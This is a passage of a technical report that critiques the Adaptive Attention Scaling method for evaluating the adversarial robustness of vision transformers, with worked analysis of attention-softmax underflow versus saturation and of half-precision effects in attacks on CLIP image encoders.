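The best factor may differ from block to block. Seven possible values in each of 12 blocks give almost 14 billion combinations, so Jain and Dutta search with gradients instead of trying them all. Their method, Adaptive Attention Scaling (AAS), gives block i its own factor s_i and looks for factors that change the model's internal features as much as possible.

They measure the change with a version of LPIPS, a distance that normally compares two images by their features inside one network. Here it compares the features of one image x in two versions of the network, with factors S and S′:

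$$D(S,S') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\lVert f_{s'_i}(x) - f_{s_i}(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert f_{s'_i}(x) \rVert_2\,\lVert f_{s_i}(x) \rVert_2},$$

where f with subscript s_i stands for the features after attention block i, and m is the number of blocks. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a trained model and keep its weights fixed. The factors of an ordinary model are all 1.
2. For a mini-batch of clean training images, draw a change δ to the factors from a standard normal distribution.
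3. Ten times, add the gradient of D with respect to the factors to δ, and clip S + δ to between 10⁻⁷ and 1 to obtain S′.
4. Keep S′ as the new factors and move to the next mini-batch.
5. After the last mini-batch, freeze the factors and run PGD or another attack on the altered model.

The search adds little time to an evaluation. Even the full search lengthened a PGD-100 evaluation by only about 5%, and on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 training images gave nearly the same result as using all 50,000.

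The argument for this objective relies on "perceptually aligned" gradients, which look like meaningful image features to a human viewer. Robust models tend to have such gradients, and LPIPS agrees well with human judgements of similarity. Jain and Dutta infer that maximising LPIPS should lead to factors with better-aligned gradients, and so remove the masking. But LPIPS's agreement with human judgements was shown by comparing two images in one network, which gives little reason to expect a distance between two networks to reflect human perception.

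They have some experimental support, though. In their examples, PGD perturbations look less noisy after AAS. LPIPS also worked better than the other objectives they tried for choosing the factors. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-100 was 58.01% with LPIPS, 59.78% with the margin loss and 60.13% with cross-entropy.

The objective has no term for logit gaps, underflow or the attack's gradient. After AAS, the gaps in the three plotted blocks reach only about 15, which Jain and Dutta present as a sign that the method works. However, step 3 clips every factor to at most 1, so the search can shrink the logits but cannot enlarge them directly. Under that limit, one would expect almost any objective to produce smaller gaps.

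The random start may also explain part of the result. When every factor is 1, any noise draw below −1 sets a factor to the lower limit of 10⁻⁷, which happens in about 16% of draws. The noise alone would therefore flatten the attention in about two of the 12 blocks on the first mini-batch. Jain and Dutta do not report a control run with noise and no objective.

### Results

The table compares the accuracy of adversarially trained models with and without AAS at ε = 8/255. The GAMA attack uses the margin loss and, in its early steps, also pushes the model's outputs away from those for the clean image. Swin-T is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, and LeViT-256 is a fast model that combines attention with convolutions.

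| Model and dataset | Clean | Clean, AAS | PGD-100 | PGD-100, AAS | GAMA | GAMA, AAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 87.43% | 87.31% | 61.10% | 58.01% | 59.78% | 57.61% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 62.47% | 62.03% | 30.01% | 27.02% | 28.97% | 26.08% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-100 | 68.03% | 67.84% | 29.75% | 26.12% | 28.07% | 25.64% |
| Swin-T, CIFAR-10 | 76.03% | 76.16% | 50.13% | 48.48% | 49.03% | 47.32% |
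| Swin-T, CIFAR-100 | 56.79% | 56.81% | 26.49% | 24.16% | 25.79% | 23.78% |
| LeViT-256, CIFAR-10 | 82.42% | 82.16% | 56.13% | 53.87% | 55.34% | 53.39% |
| LeViT-256, CIFAR-100 | 60.10% | 60.03% | 27.06% | 25.79% | 26.74% | 25.46% |

Every row shows a drop of between 1.3 and 3.6 points. The drops also appear under GAMA's margin loss, so a vanishing gradient at the output softmax cannot explain them. On CIFAR-10, AAS brought the ViT's results under different attacks closer together. Single-step FGSM left 6.7 points more accuracy than GAMA on the original model and 3.4 points more on the altered one. The gap between a weak attack and a strong one often narrows in this way when gradients become more useful.

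Jain and Dutta report three ablations on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell steadily as they applied AAS to more blocks of the same model. Across models with 8 to 20 blocks, the difference between PGD with and without AAS grew with depth. When they ran the attacks for up to 1,000 iterations, plain PGD remained weaker than PGD with AAS.

They interpret all three results as signs of masking that builds up across blocks, but a changed classifier would explain them equally well. Altering more blocks moves the model further from the original, and a deeper model has more blocks to alter. If the two versions differ in true robustness, extra attack iterations will not close the gap in accuracy.

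AAS also strengthened patch attacks on a normally trained ViT-B/16, the same kind of model as in the histograms. With an 8 × 8 patch on ImageNet-100, adding AAS lowered accuracy from 71.36% to 69.12% under a sparse version of Patch-Fool and from 74.98% to 70.52% under Gu and colleagues' attack.

### The altered model

Rescaling the output logits, as Yu and Xu did, changes no prediction, so an image that fools the rescaled model also fools the original.

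Rescaling attention logits has no such guarantee. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with logits 10 and 0 and values +1 and −1. At s = 1, nearly all the weight goes to the first token, and the output is 0.9999. At s = 0.01, the weights are about 52% and 48%, and the output is 0.05. Later layers then receive a different input, so the final prediction may change.

Jain and Dutta acknowledge that scaling changes the function the model computes, and they list a separate clean accuracy for each altered model. The supplement explains that they train a robust transformer, adjust its factors on the training data, and then "this model is given to the attacker", who cannot change the factors. They name the loss of clean accuracy as a limitation and attribute it to not fine-tuning the model after the change.

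The robust accuracies of 61.10% and 58.01% therefore belong to two different classifiers. The second measures how often the altered model withstands PGD. It would bound the original model's robustness only if the same adversarial images also fooled the original, and Jain and Dutta report no such test. They call AAS an attack, but in the usual white-box setting an attacker has to fool the model the defender deployed.

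Clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks can classify clean images about equally well and differ enormously under attack. The two models' clean accuracies differ by 0.12 points on CIFAR-10, and on Swin-T clean accuracy even rose slightly, but this doesn't show that the models are nearly the same. A change that lowers accuracy on clean images by a tenth of a point could easily lower it on attacked images by three points.

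The missing test needs only one forward pass for each adversarial image. An evaluator would run PGD on the altered model, classify the resulting images with the original model, and count an image as robust only if the original model withstands both this attack and ordinary PGD. Another option, similar to BPDA, is to keep s = 1 in the forward pass and use smaller factors only when computing gradients. In both cases, the original model would make the final prediction.

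If accuracy then fell to around 58%, AAS would be a useful attack on the original. That wouldn't establish rounding as the cause, because images made on one network can fool another more often than a white-box attack does for other reasons, as Tramèr and colleagues found with sharply curved losses.

The same problem affects the comparison with convolutional networks. Jain and Dutta found that accuracy under attack fell more when they scaled a ViT's attention by hand than when they scaled the output logits of a WideResNet, a wide convolutional network, and they concluded that masking is more severe in transformers. However, scaling attention changes the transformer's predictions, whereas scaling the output logits doesn't change the WideResNet's, so part of the transformer's larger drop may come from that change.

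### AutoAttack on the same models

Further results partly answer the objection. For several kinds of adversarial training, Jain and Dutta report AutoAttack results next to those for PGD-100 with and without AAS. They presumably ran AutoAttack on the unaltered models. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the models trained without their own method. MART, like TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training, and XCiT-S12 is a transformer with a different kind of attention.

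| Training method or model | PGD-100 | PGD-100, AAS | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 59.12% | 54.24% | 53.14% |
| TRADES | 60.12% | 55.49% | 54.03% |
| TRADES with AWP | 60.48% | 56.84% | 56.03% |
| MART | 59.13% | 54.76% | 54.12% |
| XCiT-S12 | 61.48% | 57.06% | 56.14% |
| Mo and colleagues' recipe | 60.03% | 56.12% | 55.03% |

PGD-100 overestimated the robustness of these models by 4.5 to 6.1 points. This part of Jain and Dutta's argument does not depend on AAS. But Bai and colleagues had found a similar difference for a convolutional network, so it is not specific to transformers.

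AutoAttack was also stronger than PGD with AAS in every row and in every other comparison that Jain and Dutta list. If AutoAttack ran on the original models, their true robust accuracy is lower than the AAS figures, so AAS did not understate their robustness, although the method does not guarantee this. Jain and Dutta give no AutoAttack figure for the model with the headline result of 58.01%, so this conclusion does not extend to it.

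The two columns also agree closely. Jain and Dutta state that they differ by less than one point in all cases, but the difference reaches 1.46 points for TRADES. Still, an arbitrary change to a model would probably not give results this close to AutoAttack's each time. This agreement is the best reason to think that the altered models behave much like the originals under attack. AAS therefore looks like a reasonable substitute for someone who lacks the compute to run AutoAttack, although only a test on the original model could confirm that.

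They also use AAS during adversarial training. Afterwards, the difference between PGD with and without AAS is smaller, which they treat as further support for their explanation.

### Uniform attention at almost no cost

Manually scaling the attention logits by s = 0.0001 reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 1.2 points, from 87.43% to 86.23%, which is hard to explain. At that scale, a gap of 1,000 between the two largest logits becomes 0.1, so the second-largest attention weight is 90% of the largest. Smaller gaps nearly disappear. Unless the logits were far more spread out than the histograms suggest, every token would take nearly the same average of all the values, whatever the image contained.

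Attention weights usually matter more than that. *BHViT* (2025), which describes a transformer with binary weights, notes that uniform attention undermines the attention mechanism by treating all tokens equally. *Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (2026) found that the class token's attention in adversarially trained transformers focuses on meaningful parts of objects.

Networks can do well without attention if they are trained without it. *Do You Even Need Attention?* (Melas-Kyriazi, 2021) replaced each attention layer with a feed-forward layer applied across the patches and reached 74.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.9% for a ViT of the same size. But those layers learned to mix the patches during training, whereas Jain and Dutta flattened the attention of an already trained model and did not retrain it.

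Perhaps their CIFAR-10 model made little use of its attention weights. Its attention might have been nearly uniform from the start, so that scaling down changed little. In that case its logit gaps were small, and there was no underflow to repair. If the gaps were instead as large as those in the histograms, many heads were attending almost entirely to one token. Flattening their attention should then have disrupted the model badly, unless those heads contributed almost nothing to the prediction, in which case their masked gradients would matter little too.

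When Jain and Dutta chose the factors using cross-entropy as the objective, clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. This adds to the puzzle, because that objective should favour settings that harm the predictions. The software may also have applied the factors differently from the published formula.

A very small s also works against the stated purpose. The gradient through the attention weights contains s as a factor, so at s = 0.0001 it is tiny even though no weight has underflowed. If PGD did better on such a model, it probably worked through the values and residual connections, with the attention weights close to constant.

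### Were the gaps large in the attacked models?

Histograms of the attacked models would settle much of this, but the published ones come from a normally trained model on ImageNet-100, while the main results concern adversarially trained models, mostly on CIFAR. The number of tokens also differs. Jain and Dutta used the code from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which shrinks the patches from 16 × 16 to 4 × 4 pixels for CIFAR-10. A 32 × 32 image then gives 64 patches, compared with 196 for a standard ImageNet photograph.

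Adversarial training may also make attention less concentrated. *PatchGuard* (2025) compared a normally trained ViT-Base with an adversarially trained one on brain scans and found that last-layer tokens attended to more of the other tokens in the adversarially trained model. Wider attention usually means smaller gaps, and Jain and Dutta found the largest gaps in that layer. This is weak evidence because it comes from one medical dataset.

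Another finding in *PatchGuard* is more favourable to Jain and Dutta. Within both models, images with more widely spread attention lost less performance under PGD. If spreading attention generally makes a model harder to attack, lower accuracy after scaling would suggest the attack had improved. But the finding is a correlation between groups of images, and it need not hold when someone flattens a trained model's attention.

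XCiT-S12 is a useful comparison because its design limits the attention logits. In *XCiT*, El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues (2021) compute attention between features instead of tokens, and rescale the queries and keys so that each product lies between −1 and 1. Dividing these products by a learned temperature τ gives the logits, so the gap between any two logits cannot exceed 2/τ. In 32-bit arithmetic, underflow would require τ to be below about 0.019.

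Underflow is therefore unlikely in most of XCiT's attention unless training drove τ very low. Yet AAS lowered XCiT's accuracy under PGD-100 by 4.4 points on CIFAR-10, almost as much as the 4.9 points for the ViT with ordinary PGD training. XCiT's final layers use a different form of attention to gather information into the class token, and underflow could occur there. Still, the similar drops suggest that AAS has an effect that does not depend on underflow.

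A more direct check would be to rerun PGD on the original model in 64-bit arithmetic, where λ is about 744. That would remove all underflow from gaps of a few hundred without meaningfully changing the attention. Jain and Dutta do not report such a run.

### Code, replications and later use

Nobody appears to have independently replicated the AAS results. The official conference page for Jain and Dutta's paper links to the paper and its supplement but not to any code. The published description also leaves gaps for anyone reimplementing the method. For example, the algorithm uses S′ in the distance before assigning S′ a value.

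Later researchers have cited the paper without adopting the attack. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the view that transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks. Jain and Dutta conclude the opposite in their supplement, based on a comparison of XCiT-S12 with two convolutional networks. Takahashi and colleagues ran their own tests with PGD, AutoAttack and a Carlini-Wagner attack, and deliberately avoided attacks designed for particular models.

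Adversarially trained transformers have reached much higher scores. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 71.31% for a ViT-B/2 and 74.97% for a ViT-L/2 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained with 50 million synthetic images and did not rescale attention in their evaluation. Jain and Dutta never combined AAS with AutoAttack, so their results don't show how much attention underflow might have inflated these scores.

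## Underflow and saturation compared in one attention head

Higher precision would barely change the gradient of a saturated attention head. Jain and Dutta attribute weak attacks to underflow in the attention softmaxes, but by the time an attention weight underflows in 32-bit arithmetic, saturation has already made its exact gradient far too small to influence PGD. The calculation behind this is this report's own and uses the simplest possible head, with one query and two keys.

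### One query and two keys

Let the two attention logits differ by a gap Δ, and let the keys' values be the numbers v₁ and v₂. The first key gets the weight a = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), and the head's output is o = a v₁ + (1 − a) v₂. A small change in the image changes this output by

$$do = a\,dv_1 + (1-a)\,dv_2 + a(1-a)(v_1 - v_2)\,d\Delta.$$

The first two terms are the value route, and the last is the weight route. If v₁ − v₂ = 1, their coefficients are directly comparable.

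| Gap Δ | Weight route, a(1 − a) | Value route of the first key, a | Weight route in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.993 | counts |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.99995 | counts |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | almost 1 | too small to change the sum |
| 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | almost 1 | too small to change the sum |
| 120 | 8 × 10⁻⁵³ | almost 1 | zero |

At a gap of 20 nothing has underflowed, yet the gradient through the attention weights is already about 500 million times smaller than the gradient through the values. An attacker who moved the gap from 20 to −5 would switch the output almost completely from v₁ to v₂, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a change of only 5 × 10⁻⁸. Higher numerical precision would not help, because the derivative is already correct but is a poor guide to the effect of a large change.

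### What the sum can register

The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the contributions from both routes, and PGD uses only its sign. Suppose brightening a pixel changes v₁ at a rate r, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and changes the gap at a rate g of 1 or −1. The weight route can then change the sign only if r is very close to zero, which has a probability of about a(1 − a)/2. That is about one pixel value in 300 at a gap of 5 and one in a billion at a gap of 20. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so the weight route would change about 500 signs at a gap of 5 and almost certainly none at a gap of 20.

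Rounding removes the weight route from the sum well before the route underflows. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything below 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) to 1 leaves 1 unchanged, so the weight route stops affecting the sum at a gap of about 16.6. Underflow begins at a gap of about 103, where the lost term is about 4 × 10³⁷ times smaller than the smallest term that could change the sum. If all 28,368 attention rows in ViT-Base lost a term of that size, the lost terms would total only 4 × 10⁻⁴¹.

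The same comparison works for other formats. The last column gives the factor by which another part of the network would have to enlarge the weight route, relative to the value route, before a term at the edge of underflow could affect the sum.

| Format | Gap at which the sum loses the weight route | Underflow threshold λ | Enlargement needed at λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | 7.6 | 16.6 | 8,000 |
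| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 92.2 | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 103.3 | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 744.4 | 2 × 10³⁰⁷ |

Switching from 32 to 64 bits would therefore restore the weight route's contribution to the sum for gaps between 16.6 and 36.7, but in that range the contribution almost never affects the sum's sign. At a gap of 120, a 64-bit number could store 8 × 10⁻⁵³, but the addition would round it away.

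### Why the output softmax is different

For a classifier with two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is p₂ ∇(z₂ − z₁), where p₂ is the wrong class's probability. At an output gap of 120, p₂ is the same 8 × 10⁻⁵³, but here it multiplies the entire gradient. This scaling doesn't change the gradient's signs, so in exact arithmetic PGD would take full steps in the right direction. If p₂ underflows to zero, the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move.

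*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced the FAB attack, which avoids this failure because it uses gradients of logit differences.

With more than two classes, every term in the cross-entropy gradient still has a small factor, so no large term dominates the others. The same would be true of an attention head only if the gradients along all the other paths from a pixel had vanished too.

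### Limits of the calculation

A patch can affect the class token, and therefore the prediction, only through attention. When a head ignores a key, the value route's coefficient is 1 − a, which shrinks as fast as the weight route's. If all the weights that other tokens give a patch underflowed in every layer, the gradient at its pixels would be exactly zero, and higher precision could help just as it does at the output. This seems unlikely in 32-bit arithmetic, because one usable weight on a path to the class token is enough to prevent it.

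Large projection weights may make the gap respond to a pixel much more strongly than the values do. The largest stretch factor that Lovisotto and colleagues measured for these weights was 175. In their ViT-B, the factor fell from 61 in the first layer to 4.8 in the sixth. If a token's 768 entries are each about 1 in size, its length is about 28. With a stretch factor of 175 and division by √64, the logit can then change about 600 times as fast as the key's token. This offsets only about 6.4 units of the gap (ln 600) and is far below the factor of 4 × 10³⁷ needed at the 32-bit threshold.

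In a model with many layers, later layers receive the head's output as a single vector, so any factor by which they enlarge both routes' gradients cancels when the two are compared. The routes can still differ in direction, and the other terms in a pixel's gradient may nearly cancel. But a term of 10⁻⁴⁵ could decide the sign only if those terms cancelled to about 45 decimal places, and their rounding errors are far larger than that. *Towards Robust Vision Transformers*, which blocked gradient paths to study how information flows through adversarially trained models, found that the residual path gives attackers useful information. This fits the view that an attack can get much of its useful information without the attention weights.

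**Unsaturated heads.** The derivative a(1 − a) is largest, at 1/4, when the two logits are equal. In *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) give 1/(4T) as a bound on the norm of the softmax's matrix of derivatives at temperature T. That bound is correct for a single entry, but with two equal logits the norm reaches 1/(2T). They are still right that a low temperature makes attention very sensitive when logits are close. A head with huge logits can therefore still pass back a strong gradient if its top two logits are nearly equal.

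Lovisotto and colleagues reported a 20-to-1 ratio between the routes, which would correspond to a gap of about 3 in the two-key head. Even if the projection weights enlarged the weight route by a factor of 600, the gap would be only about 9. A typical head in the early and middle layers of their classifiers was therefore probably far from underflow.

In 16-bit half precision, a term at the edge of underflow has to grow by a factor of only about 8,000 to affect the sum. Large weights in several layers might provide that, so the calculation does not rule out harm from attention underflow in this format. Jain and Dutta don't state their format, so their explanation could still be right. Underflow is much less likely in bfloat16, another 16-bit format, because its range is nearly the same as that of 32-bit numbers, but its sums lose the weight route at a gap of only 5.5.

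### Tests that would separate the explanations

Jain and Dutta found that a model is less accurate under PGD when its attention logits are scaled down. This could mean that scaling undid underflow, that it undid saturation, or that the scaled model is itself less robust. Three tests would help distinguish these explanations, as long as the original model makes the final prediction in each.

| Test | If underflow is the cause | If saturation is the cause | If the scaled model is just less robust |
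|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the original in 64-bit arithmetic | accuracy falls | no real change | no real change |
| Scale attention logits in the backward pass only | accuracy falls | accuracy may fall | no real change |
| Make images on a scaled copy and test them on the original | accuracy falls | accuracy may fall | little change |

The 64-bit attack is the most direct test of underflow. It should use the margin loss, because with cross-entropy the extra precision might also restore gradients lost in the output softmax. A version that needs less computation takes one gradient per image in each precision and counts the pixels where the gradient's sign differs. If the two-key calculation is representative, nearly all of these pixels should have gradients close to zero.

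Scaling the attention logits by s only in the backward pass gives the attack a gradient from a less sharp softmax. At a gap of 20, setting s = 0.1 reduces the gap to 2 and raises the derivative from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to about 0.1. The chain rule would multiply this derivative by s, but the evaluator can omit that factor because the derivative is already an approximation. The evaluator can also set s = 1/Δ for each row, which makes every gap 1, as MIFPE does for the output logits.

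If this attack succeeded and the 64-bit attack did not, saturation would be the likely cause. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the substitute gradient corresponds to a softer head than the real one and could point in a poor direction.

Adding images transferred from a scaled copy to an ordinary PGD attack can only lower the accuracy, so the fair baseline is two ordinary PGD runs from different random starts. The evaluator should also try copies altered in some unrelated way, such as with a little noise in the weights, to see how much any altered copy would help. A larger perturbation budget might make the result clearer. In Jain and Dutta's supplement, the drop from scaling on CIFAR-10 grew from 3.1 points at 8/255 to 7.6 at 16/255.

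The evaluator can also imitate underflow by running the attack in 64 bits and, in the backward pass only, setting to zero any attention weight below a cutoff, along with its derivative. A cutoff of 2⁻¹⁴⁹ reproduces 32-bit underflow without any other loss of precision. If zeroing these values doesn't weaken the attack, underflow was harmless, and raising the cutoff would show how large an attention gradient must be before removing it does weaken the attack.

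### Tests that researchers have run

Nobody seems to have published any of these tests for an adversarially trained vision transformer. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the nearest experiment in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*. Their Pay No Attention attack removes the weight route by treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass, and leaves the forward pass unchanged. They made adversarial images on a ViT-B/16 with ten attack steps at a budget of 16/255 and tested them on other vision transformers.

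Removing the weight route raised the success rate from 29.92% to 42.47%, although another table in the paper gives the starting rate as 26.97%. Wei and colleagues also divided the 12 attention blocks into three groups and tried every combination. The images transferred less well as more groups kept their attention gradients. Wei and colleagues believe these gradients lead the attack to exploit features specific to one model.

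This result is also evidence about saturation. If the weight route had been negligible throughout the ViT-B/16, deleting it would have changed very few signs, and the success rate should have stayed about the same. So at least some heads were passing back a substantial gradient through their attention weights. But Wei and colleagues report no success rates for the ViT-B/16 itself, so the experiment does not show whether the weight route helps an attack on the model that supplies the gradient.

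*TESSER* (2025), another transfer attack, removes attention gradients only in the deeper blocks, again to avoid patterns specific to one model. In adversarial training, Mo and colleagues randomly blocked the gradient through whole attention modules, including the value route. They describe the resulting adversarial images as "relatively weak". If a model classifies from its class token and every attention module is blocked, no gradient reaches the image.

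### Why attention logits grow

An attention logit is the product of a query and a key, so doubling both the query and key weights quadruples it. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) suggests that this is why attention logits can grow out of control during training. Researchers had seen the problem while training a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and in the paper, raising the learning rate reproduced it in small models. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, also note that query and key weights tend to grow large unless something prevents it.

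*QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that could drive this growth. When information from a token helps reduce the training loss, its key grows longer, and so does the query of the token that reads it, such as the class token. The updates to the queries depend on the keys, and vice versa, so growth in one encourages growth in the other. Ignored tokens have small attention weights and contribute little to the updates, which makes it harder for the model to start using them.

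Saturation should also slow the growth of a head's logits, because almost no gradient flows back to them. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) offer this as one possible reason why the logits in practical models stay within bounds. They gave two Gemma language models about 4,000 tokens of computer code and measured the spread between the largest and smallest logits in each attention head. The spread averaged under 6 in both models and never exceeded 32.74. Since the gap between the top two logits cannot be larger than the spread, none of these gaps would cause underflow in 32 bits.

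Jain and Dutta plotted gaps of up to about 1,000 for a ViT-B/16, which is surprising because a head that has already reached a gap of 40 gets almost no gradient to widen it further. But all the images and tokens share one set of query and key weights, so rows with small gaps can keep those weights growing, which also widens gaps that are already large. Optimisers such as Adam may contribute, because they enlarge updates when gradients are small. Nobody has tested whether either effect explains Jain and Dutta's histograms.

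### Query-key normalisation

The usual remedy is query-key normalisation, which rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before computing their products. When Govindarajan and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 on ImageNet with the original DeiT recipe, both runs crashed with standard attention, but with query-key normalisation the models reached 79.0% and 72.5% accuracy after 100 epochs. Both sizes trained successfully with a newer recipe and standard attention, so normalisation is not essential for models this large. On ViT-Tiny, normalisation lowered accuracy from 72.6% to between 71.6% and 72.5%, depending on the version.

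Normalisation can also rule out underflow, though not saturation. The version used for the 22-billion-parameter model applies layer normalisation to the queries and keys. Without learned gains, this gives each a length of √d. With d = 64, as in ViT-Base, every attention logit then lies between −8 and 8, so no gap can exceed 16. A gap of 16 is just below the underflow threshold even in half precision, but the derivative there is only about 10⁻⁷.

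Each normalisation usually includes learned gains. If these double the length of both queries and keys, the maximum gap rises from 16 to 64. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that, in a transformer for tabular data, normalisation helped to stabilise training, but learned gains and scaling factors still let the attention scales grow. Evaluators should therefore measure the gaps in a model with query-key normalisation rather than assume they are small.

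Govindarajan and colleagues also compared the robustness of standard attention with that of their own method, QUEST, which normalises only the keys. They attacked ViT-Tiny models that had not been adversarially trained. One of the attacks, SPSA, estimates the gradient from random changes to the image instead of computing it by backpropagation.

| Attention | Clean | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
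| Standard | 72.50% | 43.65% | 47.17% | 26.57% |
| QUEST | 73.33% | 45.26% | 50.70% | 27.29% |

PGD's results differed from AutoAttack's by 17.1 points with standard attention and 18.0 with QUEST, which normalises the keys. If long keys had been masking PGD's gradients, normalising them should have narrowed the difference, so they were probably not the main reason for PGD's weakness here. However, QUEST lets the queries grow, and Govindarajan and colleagues do not report the attacked models' logit gaps, so some heads may have been saturated with both kinds of attention.

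## Half precision in attacks on CLIP image encoders

Two research groups report that attacks on CLIP's image encoder are stronger in 32-bit arithmetic than in half precision, but neither has published a comparison in which only the precision changes. The reported difference has several plausible causes. The closest controlled test used convolutional networks, not CLIP.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP to predict which caption goes with which image. One encoder, often a vision transformer, turns the image into a vector, and another turns the text into a vector. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose caption vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. Many multimodal models that describe images or answer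 questions about them also use CLIP's image encoder.

### The reported difference

Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, adversarially trained CLIP's ViT-B/16 using image captions instead of class labels. They evaluated it at ε = 4/255 with AutoAttack, using the cross-entropy and difference of logits ratio (DLR) losses. In an appendix, they write that 32-bit evaluations yield "significantly stronger attacks" than 16-bit ones, so they standardised on 32 bits. They don't quantify the difference or say which models or losses they compared.

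Waseda and colleagues contrast their choice with that of Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) in *Robust CLIP*, and the two sets of results can be roughly compared. Both groups attacked what appear to be the same two adversarially trained ViT-L/14 models. On ImageNet, Waseda and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 42.0% and 33.2%, and Schlarmann and colleagues measured 44.3% and 33.3%. Each group used 1,000 images, so sampling alone could explain differences this small. Clean accuracy was about six points lower in Waseda and colleagues' tests, so the set-ups also differed, and Schlarmann and colleagues do not state the precision of their classification attacks.

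### Half precision first, single precision last

Schlarmann and colleagues do describe the precision of their attacks on OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, two multimodal models that use CLIP's ViT-L/14. They scored the models' image descriptions with CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. Each image came with five human captions, and the attack had three steps:

1. Run 100 steps of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD in half precision against each caption in turn.
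2. After each run, drop the images whose score has fallen below a threshold, which is less than 10% of LLaVA's original performance.
3. Attack the remaining images in single precision, using the caption that led to the lowest score and starting from the perturbation already found for it.

For question answering, they used the five most frequent human answers in place of captions and added targeted single-precision attacks that tried to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word". They write that higher precision makes the attack stronger but takes more compute, so they used it only on images where the lower-precision attacks had failed.

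However, an older attack that ran entirely in single precision was both slower and weaker than the new pipeline. It took 5 hours and 8 minutes on average, compared with 40 minutes. On OpenFlamingo with an encoder trained by FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues' own defence, the older attack lowered the CIDEr score to 55.6 at ε = 4/255, while the new one lowered it to 21.7. The new pipeline tried several captions, which probably mattered more than the precision.

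Evaluators still use this design. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA with a simple attack, run in half precision against one caption, and with an ensemble attack that followed Schlarmann and colleagues' pipeline. The table gives CIDEr scores on 500 COCO images at ε = 8/255. AdvXLCLIP-H is a large encoder adversarially trained on images and text from the web.

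| Image encoder | Clean | One caption, half precision | Ensemble, ending in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.30 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| FARE | 108.69 | 48.55 | 17.91 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.66 | 87.79 | 57.23 |

The simple attack gave the FARE model a score at least 30 points too high. But the ensemble changes both the number of captions and the precision, so the table does not show how much each contributes. An evaluator could isolate the effect of precision by repeating the last step in half precision from the same starting perturbations, but neither group reports doing so.

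### CLIP's logit scale

CLIP's output logits can be large enough to cause underflow in half precision. The logit for class k is

$$z_k = \frac{\cos(\text{image},\ \text{text}_k)}{\tau},$$

where τ is a temperature that CLIP learns during training. According to *MuMIC* (2022), τ starts at 0.07, and CLIP's training keeps it from falling below about 0.01 to prevent instability. *Pointer-CAD* (2026), which follows CLIP's method, expresses the same limit as a factor 1/τ of at most 100.

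When cosines are multiplied by 100, the output gap exceeds the half-precision underflow threshold λ of 16.64 if the top two cosines differ by more than 0.166. The 32-bit threshold requires a difference of 1.03, which is very unlikely when the largest cosines are around 0.3. Waseda and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.285 between ImageNet photographs and the captions for their correct classes. For a typical image to exceed the half-precision threshold, every wrong class would need a cosine below about 0.119. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, so the runner-up's cosine is probably much closer to that of the correct class. Underflow seems more likely on datasets with a few very different classes.

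In half precision, the true class's probability rounds to 1 at a cosine lead of 0.076 if there is only one serious rival, and at a lead of 0.145 even if all 999 wrong classes are tied. In single precision, this takes a lead of about 0.166 over a single rival. At that point, a half-precision attack loses its whole cross-entropy gradient, while a single-precision attack loses only the true class's term, which can still make it change some pixels in the wrong direction.

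There are good reasons to doubt that the logit scale is the main cause of the reported difference. Waseda and colleagues' evaluation included the DLR loss, which has no softmax, so underflow at the output should have weakened only part of the attack. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo pass the image features to a language model without computing CLIP's cosine logits, so the logit scale cannot explain what Schlarmann and colleagues observed with those models. Gradients could still be lost in the language model's softmax over the next word. For classification, Schlarmann and colleagues define the logits as unscaled cosines. If their code does the same, the gap between logits cannot exceed 2, which is too small to cause underflow at the output.

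### Pixel gradients and batch averaging

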